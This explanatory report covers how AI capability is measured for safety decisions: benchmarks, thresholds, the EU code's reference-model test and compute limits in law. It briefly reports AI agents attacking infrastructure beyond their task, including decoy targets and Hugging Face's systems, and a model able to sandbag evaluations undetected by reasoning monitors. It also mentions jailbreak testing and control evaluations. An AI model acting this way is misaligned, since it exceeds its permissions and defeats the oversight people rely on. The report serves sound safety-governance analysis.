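# Common capability measures for comparing AI systems in safety assessment

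## What capability means in a safety assessment

A capability measure assigns a value to what an artificial intelligence (AI) system can do, so that people can compare the system with other systems or with a fixed limit. Developers use such measures to decide whether to release a new system, regulators use them to decide which systems a rule should cover, and independent evaluators use them to check developers' and regulators' claims. Nobody can observe capability directly, and there is no agreed unit for it, so every measure is a proxy. Some measures count the computation used to train a system. Others record how well the system predicts text, how it scores across a collection of tests, or how long a task it can finish.

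### How developers make a model

The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), a synthesis by more than 100 experts, describes development as a series of stages. Developers start with a neural network, which is essentially a very large set of adjustable numbers called weights. During pretraining, they feed the network enormous amounts of text and other data. The network predicts each next piece of text, and a training algorithm adjusts the weights to reduce the error. This takes weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips. The result is a base model, which can continue a passage fluently but is not yet a dependable assistant.

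Developers then post-train the base model. They may train it further on chosen examples, and they apply reinforcement learning, which rewards the model for desirable outputs and penalizes it for undesirable ones. The reward may reflect human preferences or an automatic check, such as whether a program runs correctly. Finally, developers combine the model with other software, such as a chat window, web search and content filters, to form the complete AI system.

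Two versions of one base model can have quite different capabilities. Bengio and colleagues report that since January 2025 improvements have come increasingly from post-training and from extra computing power when the model is used, which lets it work through more intermediate steps before it answers. Assessors have to specify which version they are assessing and what software surrounds it.

### Capability, propensity and safeguards

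Suppose someone wants to use a model to break into a hospital's computer network. The model's capability is what it can do when someone makes a competent effort to elicit it. Here, that means whether it can find a flaw in the hospital's software and write a program that exploits it. The model's propensity is what it tends to do in given conditions. It might decline the request, comply with it, or break into a network nobody asked it to touch as a shortcut to some other goal. Safeguards are measures that prevent or limit the harm, such as training the model to refuse, classifiers that flag dangerous requests, monitoring, and limits on who may use the system.

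*Safety by Measurement* (Grey and Segerie, 2025), a review of evaluation methods, treats the distinction between what a model can do and what it tends to do as the most fundamental one in the field. Its example is a model that can write malicious code when instructed to but never does so otherwise. Measuring either the model's coding skill or its tendency to misuse that skill gives no information about the other. Safety assessment has historically focused mostly on capability, as *Questionnaire Responses Do not Capture the Safety of AI Agents* (2026) notes.

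Capability and propensity are easier to separate in theory than in a test. A model gives truthful answers only if it knows the facts and tends to report them, so a rise in truthfulness may mean only that the model knows more. *Capabilities Ain't All You Need* (Romero-Alvarado, Martínez-Plumed and colleagues, 2026) describes the difference mathematically. More capability never makes success on a task less likely, but too much or too little of a propensity can cause failure. The paper's example is a choice between $10 for certain, a 50% chance of $30 and a 1% chance of $500. The second option has the highest expected value, $15, but an overcautious system takes the $10 and a reckless one takes the 1% chance of $500, although both may be able to do the arithmetic. In experiments on six families of language models, the researchers shifted such tendencies in both directions and found that capability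 and propensity together predicted results better than either alone.

A model can therefore fail a test for reasons other than inability. If it refuses to write attack code, it scores zero on a test of attack code, whether or not it could have written the code. For this reason, the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body of AI developers, separates two kinds of test in its *Issue Brief* on safety evaluations before release. A maximal capability evaluation is done before safeguards are added and may use every available tool, including further training. A safeguard evaluation is done afterwards and relies mainly on prompts. In the hospital case, the first would show how far an attack could go without the refusals, and the second would show whether a determined user could still get that far with the safeguards in place.

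Even the maximal test must assume a particular attacker. The Frontier Model Forum advises against assuming an adversary with unlimited resources, and gives the example of a thief who has stolen a model's weights but lacks the data or computing power to train the model much further. It also describes uplift studies, in which one group attempts a task with the AI system and another with, say, only web search. The difference between the groups' results gives an indication of marginal risk, which is the risk a system adds to what is already possible with existing systems and tools.

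### From a raw score to a capability

A benchmark is a standardised set of tasks with a fixed scoring rule. To run one, evaluators usually place the model in a harness, the software that gives it tools, memory and a way to act. Many researchers use "scaffolding" to mean much the same thing. Evaluators also have to decide how much effort to put into elicitation, which is the prompting, tools, computing time and further training that bring out a system's capability in a test. A benchmark score depends on all of these, so a different harness or a larger computing budget can change it while the model's weights stay the same.

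Differences in computing budgets alone can make scores hard to interpret. Grey and Segerie cite a 2024 competition on abstract reasoning puzzles in which systems limited to about $10 of computing and systems allowed about $10,000 both scored around 55%. An assessment of what a poorly funded attacker could do would need to distinguish between these systems despite their similar scores.

There is a further gap between the score and the thing it is meant to indicate. In the approach that Romero-Alvarado and colleagues build on, capability is an underlying property that explains success across many tasks, including tasks outside the benchmark. A common formula, which comes from educational testing, is

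P(success) = 1 / (1 + e^(−a(θ − b)))

Here θ is the system's capability, b is the difficulty of the task, and a sets how sharply the chance of success rises as θ passes b. Researchers can't observe θ directly, so they infer it from the pattern of successes and failures. The raw score is the share of tasks solved, which depends on how hard the benchmark's makers chose to make them.

On a benchmark where every task has the same difficulty and the slope parameter a is 1, a system whose capability equals that difficulty solves 50% of the tasks. Its score would rise to about 73% with one more unit of capability, 88% with two, 95% with three and 98% with four. One more unit therefore adds 23 percentage points in the middle of the range but only 3 near the top, where the benchmark approaches saturation and the best systems become hard to tell apart.

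Test results are also stronger evidence that a model has a capability than that it lacks one. A model that breaks into a test network has the capability, but one that fails may still have it if testers did not elicit it well enough. The Frontier Model Forum and Grey and Segerie both describe capability evaluations as a way to establish an upper bound on what a model could do, which is better read as the aim than as the result. According to *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026), current tests are not yet sufficient to rule out a given harmful capability, and the worst behaviour that testers find is typically only a lower bound on the worst possible harm.

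### From a test result to a release decision

Developers act on test results through safety frameworks, which are published policies that tie capability thresholds to required safeguards. A capability threshold is a described level of capability at which a framework or law requires further action. If a model can do a certain dangerous thing, the developer must put certain protections in place before going further.

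Most of the steps in OpenAI's handling of its model Astra in August and September 2026 are public. Under the company's *Preparedness Framework*, a model that reaches the "High" level needs sufficient safeguards before deployment, and one that reaches "Critical" also needs them during development, whether or not the company plans to release it. In cybersecurity, a model is Critical if it can find and exploit previously unknown flaws of all severity levels in many well-protected, real-world critical systems without human intervention. It is also Critical if it can devise and carry out a novel attack on a well-protected target given only a high-level goal.

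On August 7, OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it could not rule out this level, based on internal evaluations and expert assessments. The lack of evidence to rule it out was enough for the company to pause internal work that did not meet stricter security requirements and plan more testing, as Axios reported in *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026).

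The further evidence appeared on September 1 in *Path to Astra* (2026). Astra scored 100% on ExploitBench, a benchmark in which models turn known software flaws into working attacks. OpenAI was concerned that test material may have entered the training data, a problem known as contamination, so it built a new set of 20 serious flaws that had become public more recently. On these, Astra managed to run its own code far more often than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, and it used two previously unknown flaws. In expert-led assessments, it also broke out of a hardened browser's protective enclosure and, separately, went from an ordinary user account to full control of a hardened operating system. OpenAI concluded that Astra met the Critical threshold. That conclusion took some judgement, because the threshold refers to "many" critical systems and the expert exercises OpenAI described covered one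 browser and one operating system.

OpenAI tested propensity separately from capability. AI agents running a cybersecurity evaluation had earlier compromised the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. OpenAI therefore planted decoy targets around very hard or impossible tasks to see whether a model would attack the surrounding infrastructure instead of doing the task. GPT-5.6 Sol targeted the decoys in 56% of tests and Astra in none. The tests were simulated and ran without the usual cyber safeguards, so the figures do not describe normal use. They do illustrate why the distinction between capability and propensity matters, because Astra was the more capable model but had the lower propensity.

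In OpenAI's tests of jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get around a model's protections, Astra refused 91.5% of requests and GPT-5.6 Sol refused 59%. Astra also has classifiers and monitoring, partly because about one request in twelve still got past its refusals. OpenAI also restricted the most advanced cyber functions to a small group of testers, as Axios reported in *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026).

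OpenAI released the model on September 3 with its Critical designation unchanged. The company allowed the release because it judged that the safeguards sufficiently reduced the risk of severe harm. Its *Safety overview* (2026) also disclosed that, in adversarial tests, Astra could deliberately underperform on evaluations without being detected by the systems that monitor its reasoning. OpenAI wrote the threshold, reported the results and made the decision, although outside testers helped search for jailbreaks.

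### Four kinds of scale

"Critical" is a level in a list, and levels can be compared in fewer ways than most numbers can. In 1946 the psychologist Stanley Smith Stevens sorted measurements into four kinds by what their values mean.

| Kind of scale | Everyday example | What it permits people to say |
|---|---|---|
| Categories (nominal) | Blood groups | A and B are the same, or they differ |
| Order (ordinal) | Finishing places in a race | B is above A |
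| Equal intervals (interval) | Temperature in degrees Celsius | B improved twice as much as A |
| True ratios (ratio) | Weight in kilograms | B is twice A |

Each kind of scale also permits everything in the rows above it. Finishing places in a race do not show whether the winner was ahead by a second or an hour. A rise from 10 to 20 degrees Celsius is twice a rise from 10 to 15, but 20 degrees is not twice as hot as 10, because the zero point is a convention. Weight has a true zero, so ratios of weights are meaningful.

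For many safety purposes, it is enough to rank systems by capability. A rule that requires safeguards for every system above a threshold needs only a reliable way to tell which systems are above it, and the levels in OpenAI's framework work this way. A claim that one developer's systems improved twice as much as another's requires a scale with equal intervals, where steps of the same size represent the same gain in capability. Raw benchmark percentages do not have this property, as the steps of 23 and 3 points in the example above illustrate. The inferred capability θ does better if the formula fits the data, but its zero is as arbitrary as that of the Celsius scale, so it cannot support a claim that one system is "twice as capable" as another.

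Researchers in the behavioural sciences often average ordinal scores, assuming that the steps between scores are roughly equal. That assumption may be reasonable for a particular test, but it needs support for that test. Using a ratio scale doesn't remove the difficulty. Computing work and working hours both have a true zero, so it is meaningful to say that one system used twice as much computing as another. Whether twice as much computing corresponds to twice as much of any dangerous ability is a separate empirical question.

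OpenAI could make its decision about Astra using tests and levels it chose itself, because the decision concerned only its own model. A regulator who wants to hold several developers to the same limit, or a developer who offers to slow down if its rivals do, needs comparisons that all of them accept. These comparisons might use a single scale, or separate tests for each danger without an overall score. The question is whether assessments of different systems must share one measure and, if so, which one.

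## Which safety decisions depend on comparing systems

Whether assessors need a common measure depends on the decision they have to make. The table lists five decisions and the simplest kind of scale that would support each.

| Decision | What the assessor compares | Scale needed |
|---|---|---|
| Test one system against a fixed threshold | The system and the threshold | Order, on tests for that danger |
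| Let a new model inherit an earlier model's assessment | Two models, danger by danger | Order, on every relevant test |
| Judge marginal risk | Expected harm with and without the system | Equal intervals, in units of harm or probability |
| Compare safety scores at equal capability | Safety results of similarly capable systems | Categories to match systems, equal intervals to adjust for a gap |
| Set limits for several developers | Every developer's systems and a common limit | Order for a ceiling, equal intervals for a limit on pace |

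### Testing one system against a fixed threshold

OpenAI's decision about Astra was of this kind. Such a decision needs only an ordinal scale, and each danger can have a separate one, so nobody has to work out whether "High" in biology represents more capability than "High" in cybersecurity.

The *Frontier Governance Framework*, which OpenAI (2026) published in May to explain how it complies with Californian and European law, has three tiers of capability for cyber attacks. A model in the lowest tier gives as much help as public resources do, or gives material help with known attack methods. A model in the middle tier removes bottlenecks for small organisations, for example by automating whole attacks on reasonably well-protected targets. The highest tier closely matches the Critical level in the *Preparedness Framework*.

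The European Union (EU) takes a similar approach in its code of practice for general-purpose AI. The European Commission released the code, a voluntary guide to complying with the EU AI Act, in July 2025, according to CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University. The Commission says the code's Safety and Security chapter applies only to the few companies that provide the most advanced models. The chapter, reproduced on the Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter* page, requires signatories to define measurable tiers of capability for the main systemic risks, the code's term for large-scale risks specific to the most advanced models. At least one tier must be above the model's current level. Signatories must also leave a safety margin, partly because testers may not have elicited everything the model can do.

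A safety margin is easy to define on a scale with measured distances. For example, an engineer who calculates that a bridge can hold 10 tonnes may set the limit at 8. Ranked levels have no measured distances between them, so an assessor can't leave 20% of a level spare. OpenAI has instead treated models as having crossed a threshold when it could not rule this out, which in effect moves a model up a whole level. This margin is coarse, but it only requires the levels to be in order.

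### Letting a new model inherit an earlier assessment

Full assessments are slow, and the EU code suggests at least 20 business days for most model evaluations. Developers often release several closely related models. If a developer has already judged one model acceptably safe and the next is no more capable, repeating all the work may seem wasteful. The argument for letting the new model inherit the earlier verdict is that people could already do with the old model anything they could do with the new one. The argument also depends on the new model's propensities being no worse and its safeguards no weaker.

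The code has a test for when developers may reason in this way, which they apply separately to each systemic risk. They first need a "safe reference model", which must meet three conditions:

- The model was on the market before the code's publication. Alternatively, it has completed the full assessment, the developer has judged its risks acceptable, and the EU's AI Office has received the report.
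- The developer knows enough about the model's design, capabilities, propensities and safeguards. The code presumes this for a developer's own models. For another company's model, the developer needs all the information that a full assessment would require, including the weights.
- There are no other reasonable grounds to believe that the model's risks are unacceptable.

A new model then counts as "similarly safe or safer" if it meets these conditions:

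- The developer does not reasonably foresee any materially different way in which the harm could come about.
- The new model scores no higher than the reference model, within a negligible margin of error, on all the relevant light-weight benchmarks. These must cover both general capabilities and the capabilities specific to that risk. The developer may disregard minor increases that do not materially raise the risk.
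- There are no known differences in capabilities, propensities or safeguards that could foreseeably cause a material increase in risk, and no other reasonable grounds to believe that the risk is materially higher.

The developer must still report to the AI Office and justify the comparison, but it no longer has to arrange independent external evaluations for that risk before release, or give outside evaluators free access afterwards. If the model qualifies for every systemic risk, it is also exempt from the six-monthly updates that the code requires for the developer's most capable models. If the reference model later loses its status, the developer has six months to find another or do the work it skipped.

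The requirement to compare models on all the benchmarks matters because a model can be weaker on average and still be more dangerous. Suppose a developer has a large model, A, and makes a smaller, cheaper model, B, with extra training on laboratory biology. The developer requires stronger biological safeguards for any model that scores above 45% (an invented figure) on a test of troubleshooting virus experiments.

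| Test | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| General reasoning | 80% | 72% |
| Mathematics | 75% | 65% |
| Programming | 70% | 62% |
| Exploiting software flaws | 60% | 50% |
| Troubleshooting virus experiments | 35% | 51% |
| **Average** | **64%** | **60%** |

An index that averaged these tests would rank B as less capable than A. If the developer therefore applied A's assessment to B, it would release a model above the developer's biological limit with the safeguards of a model well below it. B's lower scores in mathematics and programming would offset its higher virology score in the average, but they would not make its virology ability less useful to someone who wants to grow a virus.

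Under the EU test, B does not qualify for biological risk because it scores higher than A on the relevant benchmark. It could still qualify for cyber risk because it scores lower on general capabilities and on exploiting software flaws. The test therefore relies on a partial order, in which one model counts as at least as strong as another only if it scores at least as high on every measure. An average always produces a ranking, even when neither model is stronger on every measure.

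The EU test can still fail if the benchmarks miss the skill that improved. If the developer had tested biology only with textbook questions, B might have scored below A, and the improvement in its laboratory skills would not have shown. The developer would then have to notice the problem another way, such as by considering what the extra training data might have taught the model. Saturated benchmarks cause a similar problem, because two models near the maximum score look equal. Transformer's *The way we evaluate AI model safety might be about to break* gives the example of a 2024 benchmark that tests correcting errors in laboratory instructions. Within months of its release, OpenAI's o1-preview scored 75%, compared with about 79% for human experts with internet access.

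Chance also complicates these comparisons. Suppose two models have identical abilities and random variation decides which scores higher on each of five independent tests. The new model would score higher on at least one test about 97% of the time (1 − 1/2⁵). The code's allowance for a margin of error is therefore necessary, but a wide allowance could hide a real improvement. Developers can reduce this problem by running each test many times.

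Small permitted increases could also add up if each model inherited its assessment from the one before, but the code appears to prevent this. A reference model released after the code was published must have undergone the full assessment, and the code describes models with inherited assessments as having skipped parts of that process.

### Judging marginal risk against systems already available

Marginal risk is a difference between two situations:

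marginal risk = expected harm with the new system − expected harm without it

An assessor who wants to know how much risk a system adds needs a measure whose differences are meaningful, such as the probability that an attack succeeds. Differences in capability scores aren't enough by themselves, because a ten-point gain on a benchmark could help an attacker a lot or not at all.

The answer also depends on what the assessor counts as already available. Suppose a novice has a 5% chance of completing a dangerous procedure with the tools of 2021, an 11% chance with the best model now on the market and a 12% chance with a new model. The new model adds 7 percentage points over the 2021 tools and 1 over the best current model. If each of the last six releases also added 1 point, every developer could truthfully call its contribution small, even though the releases together more than doubled the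 novice's chance of success.

OpenAI avoids this problem in part of its *Frontier Governance Framework*. A model belongs in the middle tier for biological and chemical weapons if it gives novices meaningfully more help than unlimited access to the tools available in 2021 would. Because that baseline is fixed, a model does not drop out of the tier when rival models improve.

OpenAI's safeguards may depend on what its competitors do. When OpenAI revised its *Preparedness Framework* in April 2025, it announced that "we may adjust our requirements" if another frontier developer released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. It would first confirm that the risks had actually changed, publicly acknowledge the adjustment, and assess that the change did not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. It would also keep its safeguards "at a level more protective", presumably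 than the competitor's. The framework's chapter on safeguards has a section headed "Marginal risk".

A reasonable argument for such a clause is that if attackers can easily get the same help elsewhere, restricting one company's model may do little to stop them while making it less useful to everyone else. But the clause also lets the least careful developer influence the standards of more careful ones, and Fortune (2025) reported that it drew criticism. The condition about more protective safeguards limits how far OpenAI could lower its standards in response to a competitor. The clause may change, since OpenAI was rewriting the framework in August 2026, according to Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026).

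To use the clause, OpenAI would have to judge whether a competitor's system was high-risk, whether its safeguards were comparable and whether weaker requirements would increase the overall risk. A shared capability test would help with only the first judgement. The competitor's safeguards would need separate tests, and the effect on overall risk would need an estimate of harm.

The EU code also exempts a model from its security requirements if the model's capabilities are inferior to those of at least one open-weight model, meaning one whose weights anyone can download. The reasoning is that a thief gains little by stealing a model worse than a free one. But the Future of Life Institute's copy of the code gives no criteria for "inferior" like those it gives for a reference model. If model A in the example above were open-weight, B would be inferior on average, but a thief interested in virology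 would still have a reason to steal B.

### Comparing safety scores at equal capability

A more capable model may do better on a safety benchmark simply because it understands the questions better. This matters to anyone who wants to know whether a developer's safety training works, because results on many safety benchmarks tend to rise with general capability. The researcher can either compare systems of equal capability or estimate how much of the difference comes from capability and subtract it:

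adjusted difference = (S₂ − S₁) − β(θ₂ − θ₁)

Here S₁ and S₂ are the two systems' safety scores, θ₁ and θ₂ are their capabilities, and β is the average change in safety score per unit of capability across a wider group of systems. Suppose the first system scores 70 on safety and 40 on capability, and the second scores 82 and 60. If β is 0.5, the 20-point difference in capability accounts for 10 of the 12 points between their safety scores, leaving 2 that might reflect better safety work.

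The subtraction assumes that a unit of capability has the same effect everywhere on the scale. Matching systems of equal capability avoids that assumption, because the researcher only has to establish that two systems are at the same level. However, the most capable system may have no equal to match it with. Matching on an overall score can also mislead, as the average did in the virology example, because two systems with equal totals may have very different skills in the area the safety benchmark covers.

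A decision about release normally depends on the unadjusted results, because a failure does the same harm whether or not the model's failure rate is typical for its capability. Comparisons adjusted for capability are more useful for deciding which safety methods to trust or fund, and for checking a developer's claim that its own efforts have made its models safer.

### Setting limits that bind several developers

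A common ceiling needs only an ordinal scale. Unlike a private threshold, though, it needs a test that ranks different companies' models consistently regardless of how they were built, and the result should not depend on who runs the test. Other limits need more informative scales. "No more than ten points of progress a year" requires equal intervals, and "no more than twice as capable as a human expert" requires a ratio scale, which no capability score provides.

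The EU code requires each company to define and justify its own capability tiers instead of setting a ceiling of this kind. Two companies could therefore both comply while requiring the same safeguards at different levels of capability.

Developers could also set a common limit for each area instead of one overall number, for example by agreeing on a cyber test and a biology test, each with its own ceiling. That would prevent a weak score in one area from hiding a strong score in the other, but developers would have to agree on and maintain more tests.

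### The arguments for and against a shared measure

OpenAI argues for a shared measure on practical grounds. It says it increasingly makes consequential safety decisions without knowing whether other developers follow comparable standards. In September 2026, for example, it paused training and evaluation of its most capable models to do safety and security work, at what it calls "a real competitive cost". It argues that shared standards would keep cautious developers from falling behind less cautious ones. It has proposed common limits based partly on perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text.

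The complaint is reasonable, but a capability measure would resolve only part of it, because comparable standards also require information about safeguards. If OpenAI learned that a competitor's model was as capable as its own, it still would not know whether the competitor monitored the model or kept it off the internet during training. OpenAI also has a commercial interest in rules that would make rivals bear the costs it has chosen to bear.

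In *Towards Measurement Theory for Artificial Intelligence*, Perrier (2025) argues that claims that one system is safer or reasons better than another are of limited value without scales whose properties researchers have defined. In the representational theory of measurement, numbers must preserve a relation between the things measured. If system X is at least as capable as system Y, X's number must be at least as high as Y's. The relation must also be consistent, so that if X is at least as capable as Y, and Y as Z, then X is at least as capable as Z. Perrier also compares current evaluation unfavourably with physical measurement, where laboratories calibrate their instruments to common standards.

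This is a good argument for defining scales carefully, but not necessarily for using a single scale. Neither Model A nor Model B is "at least as capable" as the other until someone specifies the task or decides how much each skill counts. Perrier acknowledges that AI has many attributes that overlap only partly, and that researchers may lack a sound basis for combining them. The paper outlines a research programme rather than a finished scale.

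The objection to requiring a shared measure is that developers can judge each system by its own safety case, which is a structured, evidence-based argument that the system is safe enough for a particular use. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) describes such a process, which did not require a common scale. The company reviews each model before it moves from research to internal use and again before release, and considers whether the combined protections are sufficient for that model's capabilities and access. It relies more on isolation and monitoring during training, when it is less certain how the model will behave. It has also held back GPT-6.1 Astra because the company needed more time to meet its own safety standards.

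Safety cases are also becoming less dependent on capability scores. In the past, developers could often argue that a model was safe because it could not do anything very dangerous. Once a model has a dangerous capability, they must show that their countermeasures will stop the harm, as Transformer reported. One method is a control evaluation, in which testers assume the model is trying to defeat its safeguards and check whether it can. A capability score may help testers decide how demanding to make that test, but it does not show whether the safeguards work.

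Safety cases are also hard to compare. An article in Transformer described tests of countermeasures as rudimentary and not standardised, and Lawrence Chan of METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, said that the field was "not at all" ready to rely on them. The article predates the more elaborate safety processes of 2026, but developers can still design their own tests and decide what counts as sufficient, so two companies with favourable safety cases may not have accepted the same level of risk.

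The case against a shared measure therefore holds for fixed thresholds, where a developer needs only the threshold and good tests of its own model. It mostly holds for inheritance too. The comparison is usually between two models from the same company, so the tests need to be consistent only within that company. Marginal risk does require information about other developers' systems, but the assessor ultimately needs an estimate of harm. For both inheritance and marginal risk, a single capability score could make the decision worse by hiding a dangerous skill.

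The case for a shared capability measure is much stronger when researchers compare safety at equal capability or when developers agree on common limits. Safety cases can't replace a common scale here, because systems have to be comparable before anyone can match them on capability or hold them to the same limit. Separate scales for each danger might still be enough, depending largely on where the danger comes from. If it comes from identifiable skills such as virology or hacking, developers can set a limit on each. OpenAI's proposal is based on a broader concern, that a system vastly beyond human understanding may also be beyond human control. A list of known dangerous skills could miss that risk, so developers who share the concern have a reason to look for a measure of general capability.

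## Training compute as a common measure

Lawmakers have mostly chosen training compute, the total arithmetic used to train a model, as their measure of general capability. The unit is the floating-point operation (FLOP), a single step such as adding or multiplying two numbers. Current laws set thresholds at 10²⁵ and 10²⁶ operations.

Training compute has practical advantages for a regulator. A developer can estimate it before training ends, because it has to decide in advance how large the model will be, how much data to use and how many chips to reserve. The EU AI Act requires a developer to notify the European Commission within two weeks of a model crossing the Act's compute threshold, or of learning that it will. Measuring compute also requires no capability test, so benchmark saturation and deliberate underperformance by the model don't affect the result. The unit is the same for every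 company.

For years, compute was also a good guide to capability. Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?* describes how developers trained each major model on far more data than the last, with gains so consistent that researchers called the pattern "scaling laws".

### How to estimate training compute

For pretraining, a standard approximation is

C = 6ND

Here C is the number of operations, N is the number of active parameters (mostly the network's weights), and D is the number of training tokens (the pieces of text the model processes). N counts only active parameters because many large models use only some of their parameters for each token.

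The 6 comes from the way training works. To predict a token, the network multiplies and adds roughly once per active parameter, which makes 2 operations. Working out how to adjust each parameter takes about twice as much again, or 4 operations. A model with 200 billion active parameters (2 × 10¹¹) and 20 trillion training tokens (2 × 10¹³) therefore needs

6 × (2 × 10¹¹) × (2 × 10¹³) = 2.4 × 10²⁵ operations

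That is above a threshold of 10²⁵ and below one of 10²⁶.

Reinforcement learning adds to this compute because the model first generates text, using about 2 operations per parameter per token, and then trains on it, using about 6. If the same model generated and trained on 10 trillion tokens, it would use another 1.6 × 10²⁵ operations, bringing the total to 4 × 10²⁵.

Outsiders who don't know N or D can estimate compute from the hardware by multiplying the number of chips by their top speed, the share of that speed they achieve, and the training time. Transformer cites an analysis of leaked data suggesting that OpenAI trained GPT-4 on about 25,000 Nvidia A100 chips for 90 to 100 days. An A100 can perform about 3.1 × 10¹⁴ operations per second. If the chips averaged a third of that speed, the run took about 2 × 10²⁵ operations, and if they averaged half, it took about 3 × 10²⁵. Such estimates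 are rough, but they are usually good enough to tell which side of a threshold a model is on, unless the model is close to the threshold.

Training compute is a slightly uneven measure because a simple count of operations treats arithmetic on 16-bit numbers and on less precise 8-bit numbers alike. In a forum comment on *backslashN's Shortform* (backslashN, 2026), Vladimir Nesov notes that 8-bit arithmetic is usually about twice as fast as 16-bit arithmetic, and 4.4 times as fast on Nvidia's Rubin chips. A developer that switches to 8-bit arithmetic can therefore perform many more operations for the same money, and might cross a compute threshold without making a correspondingly better model.

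### The thresholds in law

| Law | Threshold | Training that counts | Effect of crossing it |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | More than 10²⁵ operations | All work to improve the model before release, including pretraining, generating synthetic data and fine-tuning | The law presumes that the model poses systemic risk |
| California's SB 53 | More than 10²⁶ operations | The original training run and any later fine-tuning, reinforcement learning or other material modification | The model is a "frontier model", and its developer has to publish safety information about it |
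| New York's RAISE Act | More than 10²⁶ operations | Much the same as in California | The model is a "frontier model" from January 1, 2027, when the act takes effect |

All three include compute beyond pretraining. In the example above, the total would be 4 × 10²⁵, so the model would be well over the European threshold and under both American ones.

California's SB 53 also considers company size. Frontier model developers with annual revenue above $500 million have further duties, such as publishing a safety framework. Singer, Bateman and colleagues (2026) note in *Trust but Verify*, a Carnegie Endowment report, that the law has inspired similar legal frameworks in New York and Illinois.

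The 10²⁶ figure comes from a 2023 executive order by President Biden, which required developers to report on models above it. The order set a lower threshold, 10²³, for models trained mainly on biological sequences such as DNA. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025, but the 10²⁶ figure remains in state law.

### Why equal compute can produce unequal capability

A compute threshold doesn't work as a capability threshold because the capability that a given amount of compute produces varies too much between developers and from year to year. It varies mainly because researchers keep finding better ways to train.

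*Algorithmic progress in language models* (Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues, 2024) gives the best-known estimate of this effect. It examined language models from 2012 to 2023 and found that the compute needed to reach a fixed level of performance had halved about every 8 months, with a 95% confidence interval of roughly 5 to 14 months. A fixed compute threshold would go out of date much faster at the short end of that range than at the long end.

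| Halving time | Compute needed two years later to match a model that took 10²⁶ | Time for the requirement to fall tenfold |
|---|---|---|
| 14 months | 3.0 × 10²⁵ | 47 months |
| 8 months | 1.3 × 10²⁵ | 27 months |
| 5 months | 3.6 × 10²⁴ | 17 months |

After a little over two years of progress at the central rate, a developer could match a model trained at exactly the American threshold while staying under the European one. These figures come from pretraining before 2024, and more recent estimates are less formal. Nesov guesses that techniques introduced in 2026 gave about a threefold gain. A forum post, *My picture of the present in AI*, attributes perhaps 60% or 80% of overall AI progress to algorithms and the rest to more compute and more spending on data.

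If algorithms account for 80% of progress rather than 60%, they are improving much faster. Suppose training compute doubles in a year and accounts for the rest of the progress. Measured in multiples of compute, algorithms would have contributed a factor of about 2.8 at 60% and 16 at 80%. A regulator who wanted to adjust the threshold each year to keep up with algorithmic progress would not know by how much.

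The laws count reinforcement learning, but an operation spent on it may add much more or much less capability than one spent on pretraining. Transformer reported in 2025 that training models to reason had for a time offered comparable gains for a tiny fraction of the cost. Companies had begun to spend much more on post-training by then, so the low cost may not have lasted. Epoch AI, a research organisation, estimates that GPT-5 used less pretraining compute than GPT-4.5, yet GPT-5 was the better model. Grok 4, by contrast, trained on more data than any earlier model but was not markedly better than smaller rivals.

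Developers can also save compute through distillation, in which a smaller "student" model learns from the outputs of a larger "teacher". A student with 20 billion active parameters and 10 trillion training tokens needs only 1.2 × 10²⁴ operations for its own training run, even if its teacher took more than 10²⁶. The student's total understates the compute behind its abilities, because much of that compute went into training the teacher. The EU's rule partly corrects for this by including the compute used to generate synthetic data, but generating the data usually takes far less compute than training the teacher.

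Distillation is one of several ways to benefit from a competitor's work. ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* estimates that Chinese developers are 6 to 7 months behind American ones and would be 13 to 14 months behind if they couldn't follow so closely. Followers can also adopt efficiency gains that the leaders have proven, and so do more with the same compute. Two companies that used the same amount of training compute may therefore have quite different models, depending on which competitors they could learn from.

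Finally, training compute leaves out the computing done when people use the model. A model with 200 billion active parameters needs about 4 × 10¹⁴ operations to write 1,000 tokens and 4 × 10¹⁷ to work through a million tokens of reasoning. With the extra reasoning, the model may solve a problem it otherwise couldn't, but its training compute is the same in both cases. Caputo (2025), in *Governing AI Beyond the Pretraining Frontier*, argued that the shift towards reasoning challenges laws written on the assumption that more advanced AI will come from larger pretraining runs.

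### Anthropic's disclosure

On December 4, 2026, Anthropic gave a rare indication of how much compute it uses to train its models. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, an article mostly about pretraining loss, the company's chief science officer, Jared Kaplan (2026), disclosed that most of the Claude models released that year took less than 10²⁶ operations to train, as the Chinese technology site IT之家 reported. The article adds that "in many cases they used considerably less", according to backslashN.

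Sam McCandlish, another Anthropic co-founder, clarified that the claim covers reinforcement learning and other post-training as well as pretraining, so the compute it refers to is close to what California's law counts. He also said that some of the models under 10²⁶ pushed the frontier of capabilities.

"Most" allows exceptions. Nesov points out that Anthropic's largest models, Mythos and Fable, could have used more without contradicting the statement, and guesses that several versions of the mid-sized Opus model used less. The statement also depends on Anthropic's word. Developers usually keep their compute figures secret for competitive reasons, and a company benefits from appearing to have trained leading models with little compute.

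If the claim is accurate, most of the Claude models released in 2026 were not "frontier models" under California's definition. Anthropic would still have duties under SB 53 if one of its models used more than 10²⁶ operations, but the law would not require it to publish safety information before releasing models below that threshold. Whether the models exceed the EU threshold depends on how much "considerably less" is. A model that used 4 × 10²⁵ operations would exceed it, but one that used 8 × 10²⁴ would not.

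McCandlish similarly says in IT之家's *Anthropic 称今年多数 Claude 模型训练算力低于 10²⁶ FLOPs* that compute tracks progress at the frontier less well than people expected, and that a threshold of 10²⁶ alone could miss some highly capable models. Since June 2026, Anthropic has recommended a threshold of 10²⁵ for large developers. McCandlish expects the lower threshold to affect Anthropic more than most other companies, because Anthropic believes it trains models more efficiently than they do. At the central rate in the table above, a tenfold reduction would offset about 27 months of algorithmic progress, after which the threshold could again miss some highly capable models.

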